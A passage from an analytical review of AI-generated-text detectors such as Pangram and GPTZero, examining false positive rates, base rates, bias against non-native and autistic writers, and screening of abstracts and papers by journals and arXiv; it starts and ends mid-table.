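| Novels (967) | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.6% |
| Résumés (790) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
| News (460) | 0.1% / 0.3% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 1.0% |
| Blogs (199) | 0% / 1.0% | 0.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 2.1% |
| Restaurant reviews (133) | 0.8% / 2.0% | 1.0% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% |
| Amazon reviews (80) | 0.5% / 0.5% | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 1.6% |

Errors are more common on the two shortest genres, as the theory predicts, but still rare for Pangram. RoBERTa-base wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre, and did worst on news. Longer text didn't help because the detector was built for GPT-2, so the extra text gave it little valid evidence.

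They also tested about 160 human passages of under 50 words, and about 160 from each model. Pangram wrongly flagged between 0% and 2.5% of the human passages, depending on the genre, and GPTZero between 0% and 3.3%. Originality.ai rejected so many passages that they left it out. The highest miss rates were 22% for Pangram and 44% for GPTZero, both on news by Claude Opus 4, but these seem to rest on only nine passages, of which Pangram missed two and GPTZero four. In the other genres, Pangram missed at most 7% and GPTZero at most 20%.

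These results are good for such short texts, and better than you would expect from the simple calculation with 50 tokens, but some of the machine passages were probably easy to detect. Jabarian and Imas print one that almost anyone would recognise as a chatbot's, in which Claude Sonnet 4 declines to write a joke about people with dwarfism and offers other wordplay instead.

They also ran the machine passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. Pangram then missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any genre and Originality.ai at most 21%, but GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

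### A passage alone and in context

Even when a passage meets a minimum length, its score can depend on the text around it. Pangram scored a 300-word section of Freddie deBoer's 2025 essay, well above a 75-word minimum, as fully AI on its own and fully human within the essay. In July 2026, deBoer found that he could produce such reversals fairly reliably. Pangram labelled the whole text human when he put AI text inside human text, and AI when he did the opposite.

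The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that Pangram 3 and Pangram 4 were both available that summer. Either could behave this way. In version 3.3, Pangram's new procedure for dividing documents applies only above 450 words, so a 300-word section and a 5,000-word essay may be processed differently. According to eesel AI, Pangram 4 scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens, and a further component then adjusts the labels so that they fit together across the whole document. Pangram lists as a limitation that a passage may occasionally get a different result alone than as part of a longer text.

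Some of this is reasonable. If 4,700 words of an essay look human, the other 300 are more likely to be human too, since authors who use a model for one section often use it for others. Smaller pieces of the section contain less evidence, so a detector designed to avoid false positives should not flag them. But Pangram reported high confidence both that the section was AI-written and that the essay containing it was entirely human. That is harder to defend, because the two verdicts contradict each other and high confidence can't be justified for both.

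deBoer also complains that many people read "100% AI" as a level of certainty, when it is the share of the text that the software assigned to AI.

The accuser's choice of passage also matters. A writer who has published a million words has published over 3,300 sections of 300 words. If Pangram has a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and its errors are independent, it has a 28% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them. Someone who searches for a suspicious section and reports only the one that was flagged therefore has much weaker evidence than the rate of 1 in 10,000 suggests. The same problem arises when an editor tests only the most robotic paragraph of a paper.

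### Base rates: how many flags are wrong

An editor with a flagged text needs to know the chance that it was permitted. This depends on both the false positive rate, which is the chance that a permitted text is flagged, and the base rate, which is the share of machine-written texts among all those screened.

In an example by Schnell, a detector flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones. If half of the essays are AI-generated, 95% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% of the essays are AI-generated, the figure drops to 16%.

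For peer reviews, the calculation must also account for polished text. The table compares a year with many generated reviews and a year with few, at a conference with 75,000 reviews. It assumes a detector that labels 98% of fully generated reviews, 3% of polished reviews and 0.1% of unaided reviews as AI. The first two rates are rounded from Pangram's results in the tests by Saha and colleagues. The 0.1% is a cautious assumption, since Pangram flagged none of the unaided reviews in those tests.

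| How the review came about | Flag rate | Many generated: reviews | Flags | Few generated: reviews | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully generated | 98% | 15,000 | 14,700 | 750 | 735 |
| AI-polished | 3% | 25,000 | 750 | 25,000 | 750 |
| Unaided | 0.1% | 35,000 | 35 | 49,250 | 49 |
| Total | | 75,000 | 15,485 | 75,000 | 1,534 |

Under a policy that allows AI only for polishing, flags on polished and unaided reviews are wrong. In the year with many generated reviews, 785 of 15,485 flags are wrong, or about 5%. In the other year, 799 of 1,534 are wrong, or about 52%. The detector wrongly flags almost the same number of reviews in both years, but the share of wrong flags is much higher in the second because far fewer reviews were generated. An organiser who acted on every flag that year would be wrong more often than right.

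Under a no-LLM policy, only the flags on unaided reviews are wrong. These make up 0.2% of the flags in the first year and 3% in the second. However, the detector misses most violations, 61% in the first year and 94% in the second, because it flags almost none of the polished reviews.

An organiser can also decide what share of wrong flags is acceptable and calculate the false positive rate this requires. Suppose that 1% of reviews are generated, the detector catches 98% of them, and the organiser wants 99% of flags to be correct. The false positive rate on all other reviews can then be at most about 0.01%. Pangram claims this rate overall, about 1 in 10,000, but adds that it depends on the text. The 3% false positive rate for polished reviews is 300 times the limit.

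How many wrong flags are acceptable depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, sets out a small model for conference papers with three types of author:

- Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing.
- Type B authors leave much of both the thinking and the writing to AI.
- Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up.

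The conference wants to reject only papers by Type B, but a detector flags Types B and C alike. If 40% of papers come from Type B and 20% from Type C, then two thirds of flagged papers come from Type B, even with an almost perfect detector. Rejecting a flagged paper makes sense only if this share is higher than

cost of a wrong rejection / (cost of a wrong rejection + cost of a wrong acceptance)

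If a wrong rejection is twice as bad as a wrong acceptance, the limit is also two thirds, so the conference is on the borderline. If Type C rises to 25% and Type A falls to match, the share of flagged papers from Type B drops to 62%, and the conference shouldn't reject papers on the flag alone. Jessica invented these shares for illustration, but the model shows that a conference can wrongly reject many papers even when the detector makes no technical errors.

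### Many windows, one author

A review of 350 words fits roughly into one window, while a full paper contains many. This could make verdicts on papers far more reliable. Suppose that a person wrote a paper and had a model polish it, that it has 20 windows, and that the detector wrongly flags each with a probability of 3%. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags more than half of the windows is

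Σ C(20, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 11 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k windows out of 20. The answer is about 2 in a trillion. The rule matters enormously here, because the chance that the detector flags at least one of the 20 windows is 46%. An editor who questions every author with a flagged window would question nearly half of those who only polished their papers.

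The figure of 2 in a trillion holds only if the windows are independent, which is doubtful. The same person wrote all 20, with the same favourite words and sentence patterns, and usually had the same model polish them with the same prompt. If something in that style resembles AI writing, it will appear in most of the windows.

A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose 2% of authors have a style that leads the detector to flag 80% of their windows, while it flags 1.4% of windows by everyone else. The average is still 3% per window, but the detector will now flag more than half of the windows in almost every paper by that 2%. The chance of a wrong verdict on a randomly chosen polished paper rises from 2 in a trillion to 2 in 100. A test that reported only the average rate per window would not reveal this difference.

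Saha and colleagues make the same point about their 3%, which is essentially a rate per window. They think polishing alone would be unlikely to push a paper past the 50% mark if errors were independent, so their results don't contradict the rejections at NeurIPS. But their reviews are too short to show whether errors on the same author's text are correlated, and they advise against extrapolating from windows to papers in either direction.

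Personal style also limits how much longer texts can help. In the earlier calculation, the noise shrank steadily as the number of tokens grew. Suppose that authors differ in their average log probability per token with a standard deviation of 0.1. This variation doesn't shrink with length, because an author's habits persist throughout a text. It lowers the separation at 1,000 tokens from 3.8 to about 2.4 standard errors, and no text, however long, could raise it above 3.

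The risk of at least one false flag grows when a person submits several texts. A reviewer who polishes five reviews has a 14% chance that the detector labels at least one of them AI, if each has an independent 3% risk. In the study of admissions essays, false positive rates also rose when the researchers counted applicants instead of essays. If errors cluster by author, fewer people get a wrong flag, but those who do are likely to get several. An organiser who treats a second flag as independent confirmation would then be most confident about the people whose natural style the detector misclassifies.

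## False positives for non-native and professionally edited English

If a detector wrongly flags one person's text because of their writing habits, it may also flag text by everyone who shares those habits. Researchers worry most about people who write English as a second language. These writers tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences than native speakers, so a language model can predict their prose more easily. Many of the authors and reviewers whose work editors screen belong to this group.

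### Seven detectors in March 2023

Much of the concern about these false positives goes back to a small study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and, for comparison, 88 essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 years old). The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum and dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

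They then had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with the word choices of a native speaker and simplify the American essays to read as if a non-native speaker had written them.

| Essays | Share flagged, average of seven detectors |
|---|---|
| TOEFL, as written | 61.2% |
| TOEFL, vocabulary enriched by ChatGPT | 11.8% |
| American eighth grade, as written | 5.2% |
| American eighth grade, vocabulary simplified by ChatGPT | 56.7% |

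All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of them. A teacher who kept trying detectors until one flagged the essay could have wrongly accused almost every student.

The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others, measured with GPT-2 XL. The rewriting experiment also suggests that low perplexity causes false positives. Enriching the vocabulary raised perplexity and cut the number of flags by four fifths, while simplifying vocabulary lowered perplexity and multiplied the number of flags by 11.

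Emi (2025), in *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*, objects that Liang and colleagues still counted the rewritten essays as human. That's a fair complaint about the labels, since a detector that flags text edited by ChatGPT may be right to do so. But word choice can explain why the share of flagged essays fell in one set and rose in the other, whereas ChatGPT's involvement can't, because it edited both sets.

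The comparison between native and non-native writers is weaker because the two groups also differed in age, topic and type of essay. Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study with relatively small samples and note that most of the detectors were built on GPT-2.

Liang and colleagues also looked at scientific writing, using the abstracts of 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity (p = 0.035), and the difference remained after adjusting for the papers' review ratings (p = 0.033). However, both tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Liang and colleagues don't report how large the difference was. They also don't report whether any detector flagged the abstracts, so their evidence of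 wrongful flags comes entirely from exam essays.

Richer vocabulary also helped machine-written text evade the detectors. After ChatGPT revised 31 of its own college admission essays in more literary language, the highest detection rate fell from 100% to 13%. For generated scientific abstracts, more technical language reduced the highest rate from 68% to 28%.

Liang and colleagues strongly advised against using detectors to evaluate people, especially non-native speakers. Liang (2026) reprints the study in a doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, and still concludes that adopting detectors introduces systematic bias. But the data are from March 2023, and both detectors and chatbots have changed a great deal since then.

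### Later tests of essays and articles

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, studied the question with its own detectors. Jiang, a research scientist at ETS, reports that the detectors identified GRE essays written by ChatGPT with close to 100% accuracy. The researchers then compared the detectors' results for native and non-native speakers. Emi says the sample had around 2,000 pieces of writing by non-native speakers.

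Hao (2026), who worked on the study, says in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that it showed carefully developed detectors aren't necessarily biased against non-native speakers. According to Emi, these detectors used perplexity as one of their features. So a detector can use perplexity without treating non-native speakers unfairly, at least if its training data contain enough of their writing for it to learn how predictable their essays normally are.

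But unlike an editor, ETS knows the essay questions in advance, supervises the test and has many human answers to each question. Hao says this makes detection easier than in open settings, and warns that detectors may still have unequal error rates for second-language writers. Hao nevertheless opposes banning detectors, and compares a ban to outlawing cars because of accidents.

Turnitin tested its own detector on human-written texts that were not in its training data (Adamson, *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*). The test used up to 2,000 texts for each combination of native or non-native writer and shorter or longer text. For texts of at least 300 words, the difference in false positive rates between native and non-native writers was small and not statistically significant. Emi gives the rates as 1.4% for non-native writers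 and 1.3% for native writers.

That result doesn't show that the rates are equal. If each group contained the full 2,000 texts, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate for non-native writers could be more than 1.5 times the rate for native writers.

For texts of 150 to 300 words, Adamson found a larger gap, and false positives significantly above Turnitin's 1% target. Adamson notes that all of Liang's TOEFL essays had fewer than 150 words. Length therefore seems to matter, but Turnitin's test doesn't contradict Liang's result, because it included no texts that short. A 250-word abstract would fall in the range with the larger gap. Most of the non-native texts were short essays similar to secondary-school work, and Adamson had no comparable collection of full-length university papers.

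Emi, who works at Pangram, ran the company's detector on four public collections of writing by English learners, all of which Pangram had kept out of its training data.

| Collection | Texts | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| PELIC | 15,423 | 7 |
| ICNALE | 5,600 | 1 |
| ELLIPSE | 3,907 | 0 |
| Liang's TOEFL essays | 91 | 0 |
| Total | 25,021 | 8 |

This is a false positive rate of 0.032%, which Emi describes as not significantly higher than Pangram's general rate of 0.01%. But the difference appears to be significant, because at a rate of 0.01% one would expect 2.5 false positives in this many texts, and eight or more would occur less than 1% of the time. Pangram probably flags learners' writing more often than other human writing, but still only about one text in 3,100.

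Emi attributes the low rate partly to training on non-native English, informal writing and many other languages. Pangram also prompted language models to imitate non-native speakers when generating machine texts for training. Like Pangram's other mirrors, these texts are meant to stop the classifier from treating one style, in this case simple English, as a sign of human or machine authorship.

Pangram 4 had no false positives on the 25,996 PERSUADE essays, including those by English learners and students with disabilities, according to the company's announcement, which Bender quotes. The total is little evidence about English learners unless we know how many of the essays they wrote. If they wrote 2,000, zero false positives would rule out only rates above about 0.15%. It is also unclear how well the result applies to journals, since Pangram says its detector performs best on essays, creative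 writing and reviews, and describes scientific papers as more formulaic and technical.

The best independent evidence comes from real applications to an American master's programme in public policy. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* analyses 7,462 applications, each with essays of 250 to 500 words. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays written before ChatGPT's release. The researchers found no evidence that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones, or applicants who had taken an English test more often than those who hadn't. GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software but didn't run the study. These applicants are more like the people who submit papers to journals than schoolchildren are, although a personal essay is quite different from a paper.

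Some critics make almost the opposite argument to Liang's, that detectors penalise people for writing too well. The Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers* argues that AI borrowed its fluency from people, so institutions should be careful about accusing someone of sounding like a machine. The blogger Cremieux responded by running older articles from the same magazine through Pangram. Whitcomb (2026) reports in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* that Pangram flagged none of 150 articles from before 2024. The share flagged began to rise in 2024 and grew sharply in 2025 and 2026.

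Pangram's chief executive told Cremieux that the company had not trained its detector on the magazine. If so, the test is good evidence against a large bias towards flagging this kind of prose. It can't rule out a small one, because a detector with a false positive rate of 2% would flag none of 150 articles about 5% of the time. The magazine's contributors write fluent, formal English, so the result is weak evidence about people who are still learning the language. The later rise probably reflects real use of language models, whether for drafting or only for corrections.

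### The same manuscripts before and after editing

Most of these tests compare texts by different people, who may also write about different subjects. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) instead compares two versions of the same text. It uses 135,389 documents that non-native writers sent to Wordvice, an English editing company, between 2018 and 2025, each paired with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. Wordvice lets its editors use AI grammar checkers for mechanical errors but forbids AI rewriting.

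The editors kept the structure but changed a lot of wording, with a median of 196 edits per document. The median length changed by only 6.5 words. Since the author and content stayed the same, any change in a detector's score must come from the editing.

Park and colleagues ran both versions through 13 open detectors. The table shows the false positive rates for the 104,752 documents from 2018 to 2022, which they treated as entirely human-written.

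| Detector | Type | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank, log-likelihood, entropy, GLTR | Token statistics | 99.8–100% | 99.9–100% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| BiScope | Zero-shot | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| DiVeye | Zero-shot | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| DetectLLM-LRR | Zero-shot | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI, for GPT-2) | Trained | 93.1% | 93.9% |
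| RADAR | Trained | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Trained | 16.7% | 7.6% |

These rates depend heavily on how Park and colleagues set the thresholds. They converted each detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged every document that scored above 0.5. For log-likelihood, their formula gives 0.5 at an average of −5 per token, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 148. The human-written radiology abstracts that Elek and colleagues studied had a median perplexity of 36, so this rule would flag nearly all of them as machine-written. The rates close to 100% are therefore the result of an unsuitable threshold and provide almost no evidence about non-native writing.

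Fast-DetectGPT has the same problem. Its threshold was zero, about where human texts normally score. A sensible threshold would therefore be higher and would flag fewer than 25.2% of the manuscripts.

Park and colleagues may have reversed the Binoculars scale. In the published method, a low ratio indicates machine text, but the formula they list gives a higher AI score to a higher ratio. The 0.0% is correct if they inverted the ratio first. Otherwise, the average manuscript had a ratio of about 0.91, barely above the published threshold of 0.901, and that method might have flagged many manuscripts. Heavier editing also went with higher scores from Fast-DetectGPT but lower scores from Binoculars. A reversed scale would explain this difference, which is odd because the two methods compare nearly the same quantities.

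The changes after editing are more informative than the rates. Human editing made MAGE less likely to flag a document and Fast-DetectGPT more likely. The effect on MAGE grew with the amount of editing, with the average score falling by 0.03 for the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 for the most heavily edited fifth. But the effects were mostly modest. Scores shifted enough to meet conventional standards of practical significance for only seven of the 13 detectors, and the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes.

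A small average effect can still matter to individual authors. For Fast-DetectGPT, the rise from 25.2% to 31.6% amounts to about 6,700 more documents. An author who paid for professional English editing could be suspected of submitting machine-written text as a result.

Such changes in the false positive rate depend on the threshold, although Park and colleagues say they don't. Editing changes the verdict only if it moves a document across the threshold. The token statistics also moved towards "AI" after editing, but their false positive rates were already near the maximum and could barely rise.

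Editing had less effect on documents from 2023 to 2025. The average drop in MAGE's score shrank from 0.13 to 0.03. Park and colleagues suggest that polished language has become more common. Some clients may also have corrected their drafts with a chatbot first, leaving the editors less to change.

Several limits make it hard to apply these results to journals:

- Only 53% of the documents came in for academic editing. Another 38% were for admissions, and the rest included business documents and practice for the TOEFL.
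- The study included no commercial detectors such as Pangram or GPTZero.
- It included no native writers, so it can't measure a gap between native and non-native English.
- It included no machine-written texts, so it measured only one kind of error.
- Some clients may have used translation software before 2023, which can also raise a detector's score, as Cabanac and colleagues found.

Jeong also works for Wordvice, which sells the kind of editing the study examines. The paper gives conflicting false positive rates for the same original documents: 16.7% and 21.9% for MAGE, and 88.3% and 75.8% for RADAR. Both sets of rates move in the same direction after editing, which is another reason to rely more on the direction than on the rates themselves.

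### Published abstracts and autistic writers

Pratama (2025), in *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, tested the fairness of GPTZero, ZeroGPT and a web tool called DetectGPT on 72 journal abstracts from 2021 or earlier. Half were by authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries, and half were by authors in countries where most people don't speak English. Pratama also had ChatGPT o1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental write new abstracts from the titles and improve the readability of the originals.

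Pratama concludes that the tools' errors disproportionately affected non-native authors and certain disciplines. The finding is relevant because it comes from real abstracts, but each group contained only 36, so a single abstract changes a group's error rate by 2.8 percentage points. Pratama also counted an original abstract as a false positive whenever a tool did not label it "human", so labels such as "uncertain" raised the false positive rates.

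An author's institution is also an unreliable indicator of their first language. In *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, Du and Koga (2025) criticize another study on this point, noting that many researchers at American institutions grew up or trained in non-English environments. The same objection applies to Pratama's groups and to the ICLR authors in Liang's study. Misclassifying authors this way would usually make a real difference between the groups look smaller.

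Autistic writers have reported similar false accusations. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums about autism and 1.5% of posts from general forums. For about 33,000 of the longer posts, each cut to exactly 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

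The difference is statistically significant but small. Chambers and Kelley inferred who was autistic from the forum each person posted in, and some of the posts date from after ChatGPT's release, so a few may be machine-written. Low perplexity doesn't seem to explain the gap, because posts from the autism forums had roughly the same perplexity as the others, or slightly higher. These rates can't be assumed to hold for current detectors. They are also far below the 93.1% that Park and colleagues measured for OpenAI's old detector, so how researchers set up the software may matter as much as the writing.

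### Unaided writing and corrected English

A detector can flag text that a non-native author wrote without help, which is a mistake under any policy. Such false positives were common in Liang's 2023 tests, but later results for Pangram and GPTZero suggest that they are now rare with the best commercial detectors, at least on essays. There is much less evidence about papers, and the problem may persist with older or free tools.

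Second, a detector can flag an author who used a model to correct their English or translate their writing into English. This is a false positive only where the rules allow such help. Emi acknowledges that non-native students are more likely to improve their writing with tools such as ChatGPT, and that enough of this editing triggers detectors.

In the admissions study, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones in the 2025 cycle. It had shown no such gap before ChatGPT, so most of the difference probably reflects real use of AI. International applicants' essays also improved more after ChatGPT's release. Across all applicants, the gains were largest in grammar, style and clarity, as one would expect if many applicants wanted help with their English.

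A detector can flag non-native writers more often, even if it gives identical texts the same score, because more of them use a model to polish their English. Suppose that 40% of non-native reviewers and 15% of native reviewers have a model polish their reviews, and that nobody uses one to write a review from scratch. The detector labels 3% of polished reviews and 0.1% of unaided ones as AI. Out of 1,000 reviewers in each group, it flags about 13 non-native reviewers and 5 native ones. If the conference allows polishing, all 18 flags are false positives.

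The rate for polished text can also be much higher than 3%. Du and Koga summarise a study in which Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT polish letters written by people. Before polishing, 97% to 100% of the letters passed as human. Afterwards, 75% to 85% were flagged as AI-generated, although only 15% to 25% were flagged with high confidence.

In 2023, Liang and colleagues noted that non-native writers might need AI tools to avoid being mistaken for AI. In Wang's results, however, the letters passed as human-written until ChatGPT improved them, so authors who use AI tools for this purpose today may be creating evidence that could be used to accuse them.

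Researchers can hire a human editor instead of using a model, but Pratama notes that professional proofreading can be prohibitively expensive and that language models are cheaper. A journal that permits professional editing but penalizes the same corrections from a model therefore puts authors who can't afford an editor at a disadvantage.

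## Accuracy on abstracts and full papers

Most evidence on non-native writers comes from essays, but editors screen abstracts and papers. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 642 English abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 appeared in 2013–15, before ChatGPT, and 336 in 2023–25. The researchers counted an abstract as flagged if a detector scored it 0.5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

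### Abstracts from before and after ChatGPT

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older abstracts, but a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would also flag none of them about 5% of the time. The paper's confidence interval of 0% to 0% is misleading because it comes from resampling the observed results, and resampling can't produce a false positive from a sample that contains none.

In the AACR's much larger sample, Pangram flagged 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. Evanko and Di Natale report that only seven of those 18,467 abstracts scored 0.9 or more, so an editor who acted only on such scores would have wrongly suspected about one abstract in 2,600. They included methods sections because they had seen detectors wrongly flag them in the past, but Pangram flagged only 13 of 18,303 (0.07%), a lower rate than for abstracts.

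On the recent abstracts, the results that Karr and colleagues report differ sharply by field.

| Field | Abstracts, 2023–25 | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 95 | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Computer science | 83 | 9.6% | 6.0% |
| Political science | 79 | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| Theology | 79 | 26.6% | 15.2% |
| All four | 336 | 14.9% | 8.9% |

These are flag rates, because nobody knows which authors used a language model. Karr and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also interpret the gap between fields as a sign that detectors make more errors on some kinds of scholarly prose. Their own data suggest a different explanation. The detectors flagged none of the 152 theology and political science abstracts from 2013–15, and they should have flagged some if ordinary prose in those fields looked machine-written. A sample of that size could have missed a false positive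 rate of 2%, but not one of 25%.

AI use may also be harder to detect in chemistry than in theology, but not by enough to explain the gap between their flag rates. When a model rewrote the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 92.4% of the theology rewrites and 73.7% of the chemistry ones, so the theology rate was about 1.25 times the chemistry rate. For the original abstracts, it was nearly 13 times the chemistry rate. The simplest explanation is that more of the theologians had used a model, although the sample is small and Pangram flagged only two of the original chemistry abstracts.

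Karr and colleagues also found that both detectors' scores rose with the share of long words and of words from the Academic Word List, a standard list of 570 headwords common in scholarly English, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.35. These correlations do not establish that academic vocabulary puts honest authors at risk, because the calculation combined original abstracts with machine rewrites. If the model added such words when it rewrote an abstract, the correlation would appear even if the detectors treated every human author alike. When the researchers averaged over all versions of each paper, the correlations fell to between 0.07 and 0.15.

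The third detector was GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model. It flagged 46.7% of the abstracts from 2013–15 as AI-written, although they predate ChatGPT. An editor who pastes an abstract into a chatbot and asks whether AI wrote it will therefore learn very little from the answer.

### Abstracts that a model rewrote

For each of the 642 papers, Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, write three new versions of the abstract. The table shows the share of abstracts in each version that the detectors flagged.

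| Task for the model | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the abstract | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Rewrite the abstract with the paper as context | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Write a new abstract from the paper | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Pangram caught nearly all of the newly written abstracts, and GPTZero caught about 85% of them. The first row is harder to interpret because Karr and colleagues asked the model to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to change at least something, with no limit on how much. They present this as a stand-in for AI help that complies with the rules, and conclude that detectors penalize honest editing, but they acknowledge in an appendix that it is closer to light generative rewriting than to correcting grammar.

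If a journal allows only polishing, whether these flags are correct depends on how much rewriting it counts as polishing. Karr and colleagues therefore avoid calling 64% a false positive rate, and warn against comparing it directly with the share of machine text that a detector misses.

The figure is far higher than the 3.1% of polished peer reviews that Pangram 3.0 labelled "AI" in the experiment by Saha and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from what counts as a flag, since a threshold of 0.5 includes text that Pangram's newer versions call moderately assisted. But even counting every review labelled "Mixed", Pangram flagged only about 25% of the polished reviews. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 also lowered the share of recent abstracts flagged only from 80.1% to 79.8%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the instructions and the type of text. Authors may consider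 it polishing whether they ask a chatbot to "fix the English" or to "make this sound better", but Pangram may flag only the result of the second request.

Pangram flagged 80% of the rewrites of recent abstracts but 64.4% of the rewrites of old ones, perhaps because some of the recent originals already contained machine-written text. It had flagged 14.9% of the recent originals before they were rewritten. If it flagged all the rewrites of those and 64.4% of the rest, the total would be about 70%. Some of the other originals may also have had lighter AI editing that left them just below the threshold, which would help explain the higher observed rate.

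GPTZero's low rates in the first row are partly due to its threshold. It separated the old originals from their rewrites with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.98 for Pangram, so it ranked most of them correctly but scored many rewrites below 0.5. When software rewrote the machine-written versions to avoid detection, both detectors flagged at most 4% of them. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote an abstract.

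### An abstract as a stand-in for the paper

Submission systems often store abstracts as plain text, which makes them easier to screen than whole manuscripts. But authors may use a model for the abstract and write the rest themselves. Evanko and Di Natale found that Pangram flagged 23% of abstracts and 10% of methods sections in the AACR's manuscripts from 2024.

Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, ran Pangram on the titles and abstracts of computer-science papers posted to arXiv from 2023 to 2025. They then ran it on the full text of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged only 249 of them (58%). An editor who judged these papers by their abstracts alone would therefore have contradicted Pangram's full-text result in about four cases out of ten.

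The rate was 59% for ordinary papers and 51% for review papers, which summarise existing research. Elazar and Antoniak infer that people writing review papers more often use a model for the abstract alone. With only 65 review papers in the comparison, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Elazar and Antoniak checked only papers with flagged abstracts, so they could not find a machine-written paper with a human-written abstract.

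Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, used Pangram 3.1 to score each section of 230 manuscripts submitted to the management journal *Organization Science*. They chose manuscripts with low-, medium- and high-scoring abstracts. When the abstract scored above 0.7, scores were high throughout the manuscript, especially in the introduction, theory, discussion and conclusion. However, some manuscripts had low-scoring abstracts and high-scoring bodies, and some had the reverse. The researchers conclude that abstracts are a reasonable guide to the average level of AI use, but not to AI use in any particular manuscript.

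### Screening by repositories and journals

In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science. It said many were machine-written but gave no figures, so Elazar and Antoniak tried to measure the problem. In 2025, Pangram flagged the abstracts of 43.3% of review papers (including position papers) and 23.3% of other papers. Reviews were more likely to be flagged, as arXiv had suggested, but arXiv receives far fewer of them. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that about 4,800 reviews and 26,800 other papers had flagged abstracts, so a ban on reviews would miss about 85% of these papers.

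The ban would also affect some fields much more than others. Reviews made up 49% of the papers in Computers and Society but only 2% of those in Computer Vision. The data include only papers that arXiv had posted, so its moderators may have rejected some of the worst submissions.

Elazar and Antoniak checked these results with Alpha, a method that estimates the machine-written share of a whole collection from the adjectives in it. On computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022, Pangram flagged nothing, but Alpha put the machine-written share at 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers. They corrected Alpha's later estimates for these errors with a standard formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen adjustment:

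true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If Alpha detects all machine-written text and its estimate for a set of reviews is 30%, the corrected share is (30 − 13.1) / (100 − 13.1), or about 19%. After this correction, Alpha's estimates for 2025 were 28.2% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers. These were lower than Pangram's estimates but followed the same pattern.

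The correction makes little difference for a detector with few false positives. The AACR's figure of 23% of abstracts rises to 23.5% if Pangram has a false positive rate of 0.22% and catches 97% of machine-written abstracts, as it did in the tests by Karr and colleagues.

Rates also vary between journals in the same field. At the AACR in 2024, Evanko and Di Natale found that Pangram flagged 12% to 15% of abstracts at three journals and 28% to 33% at two others. A publisher that applied one rule to all its journals would give their editors very different workloads.

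Gartenberg and colleagues examined 6,957 submissions to *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026. By the end of that period, more than half of the abstracts showed some AI use, which they defined as a score of 15% or more. They describe their cut-offs as judgement calls. Their own article, which AI had lightly copy-edited, scored 8.8%, so it would have counted as having little or no AI writing. The table shows what happened to submissions after ChatGPT's release.

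| Pangram score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
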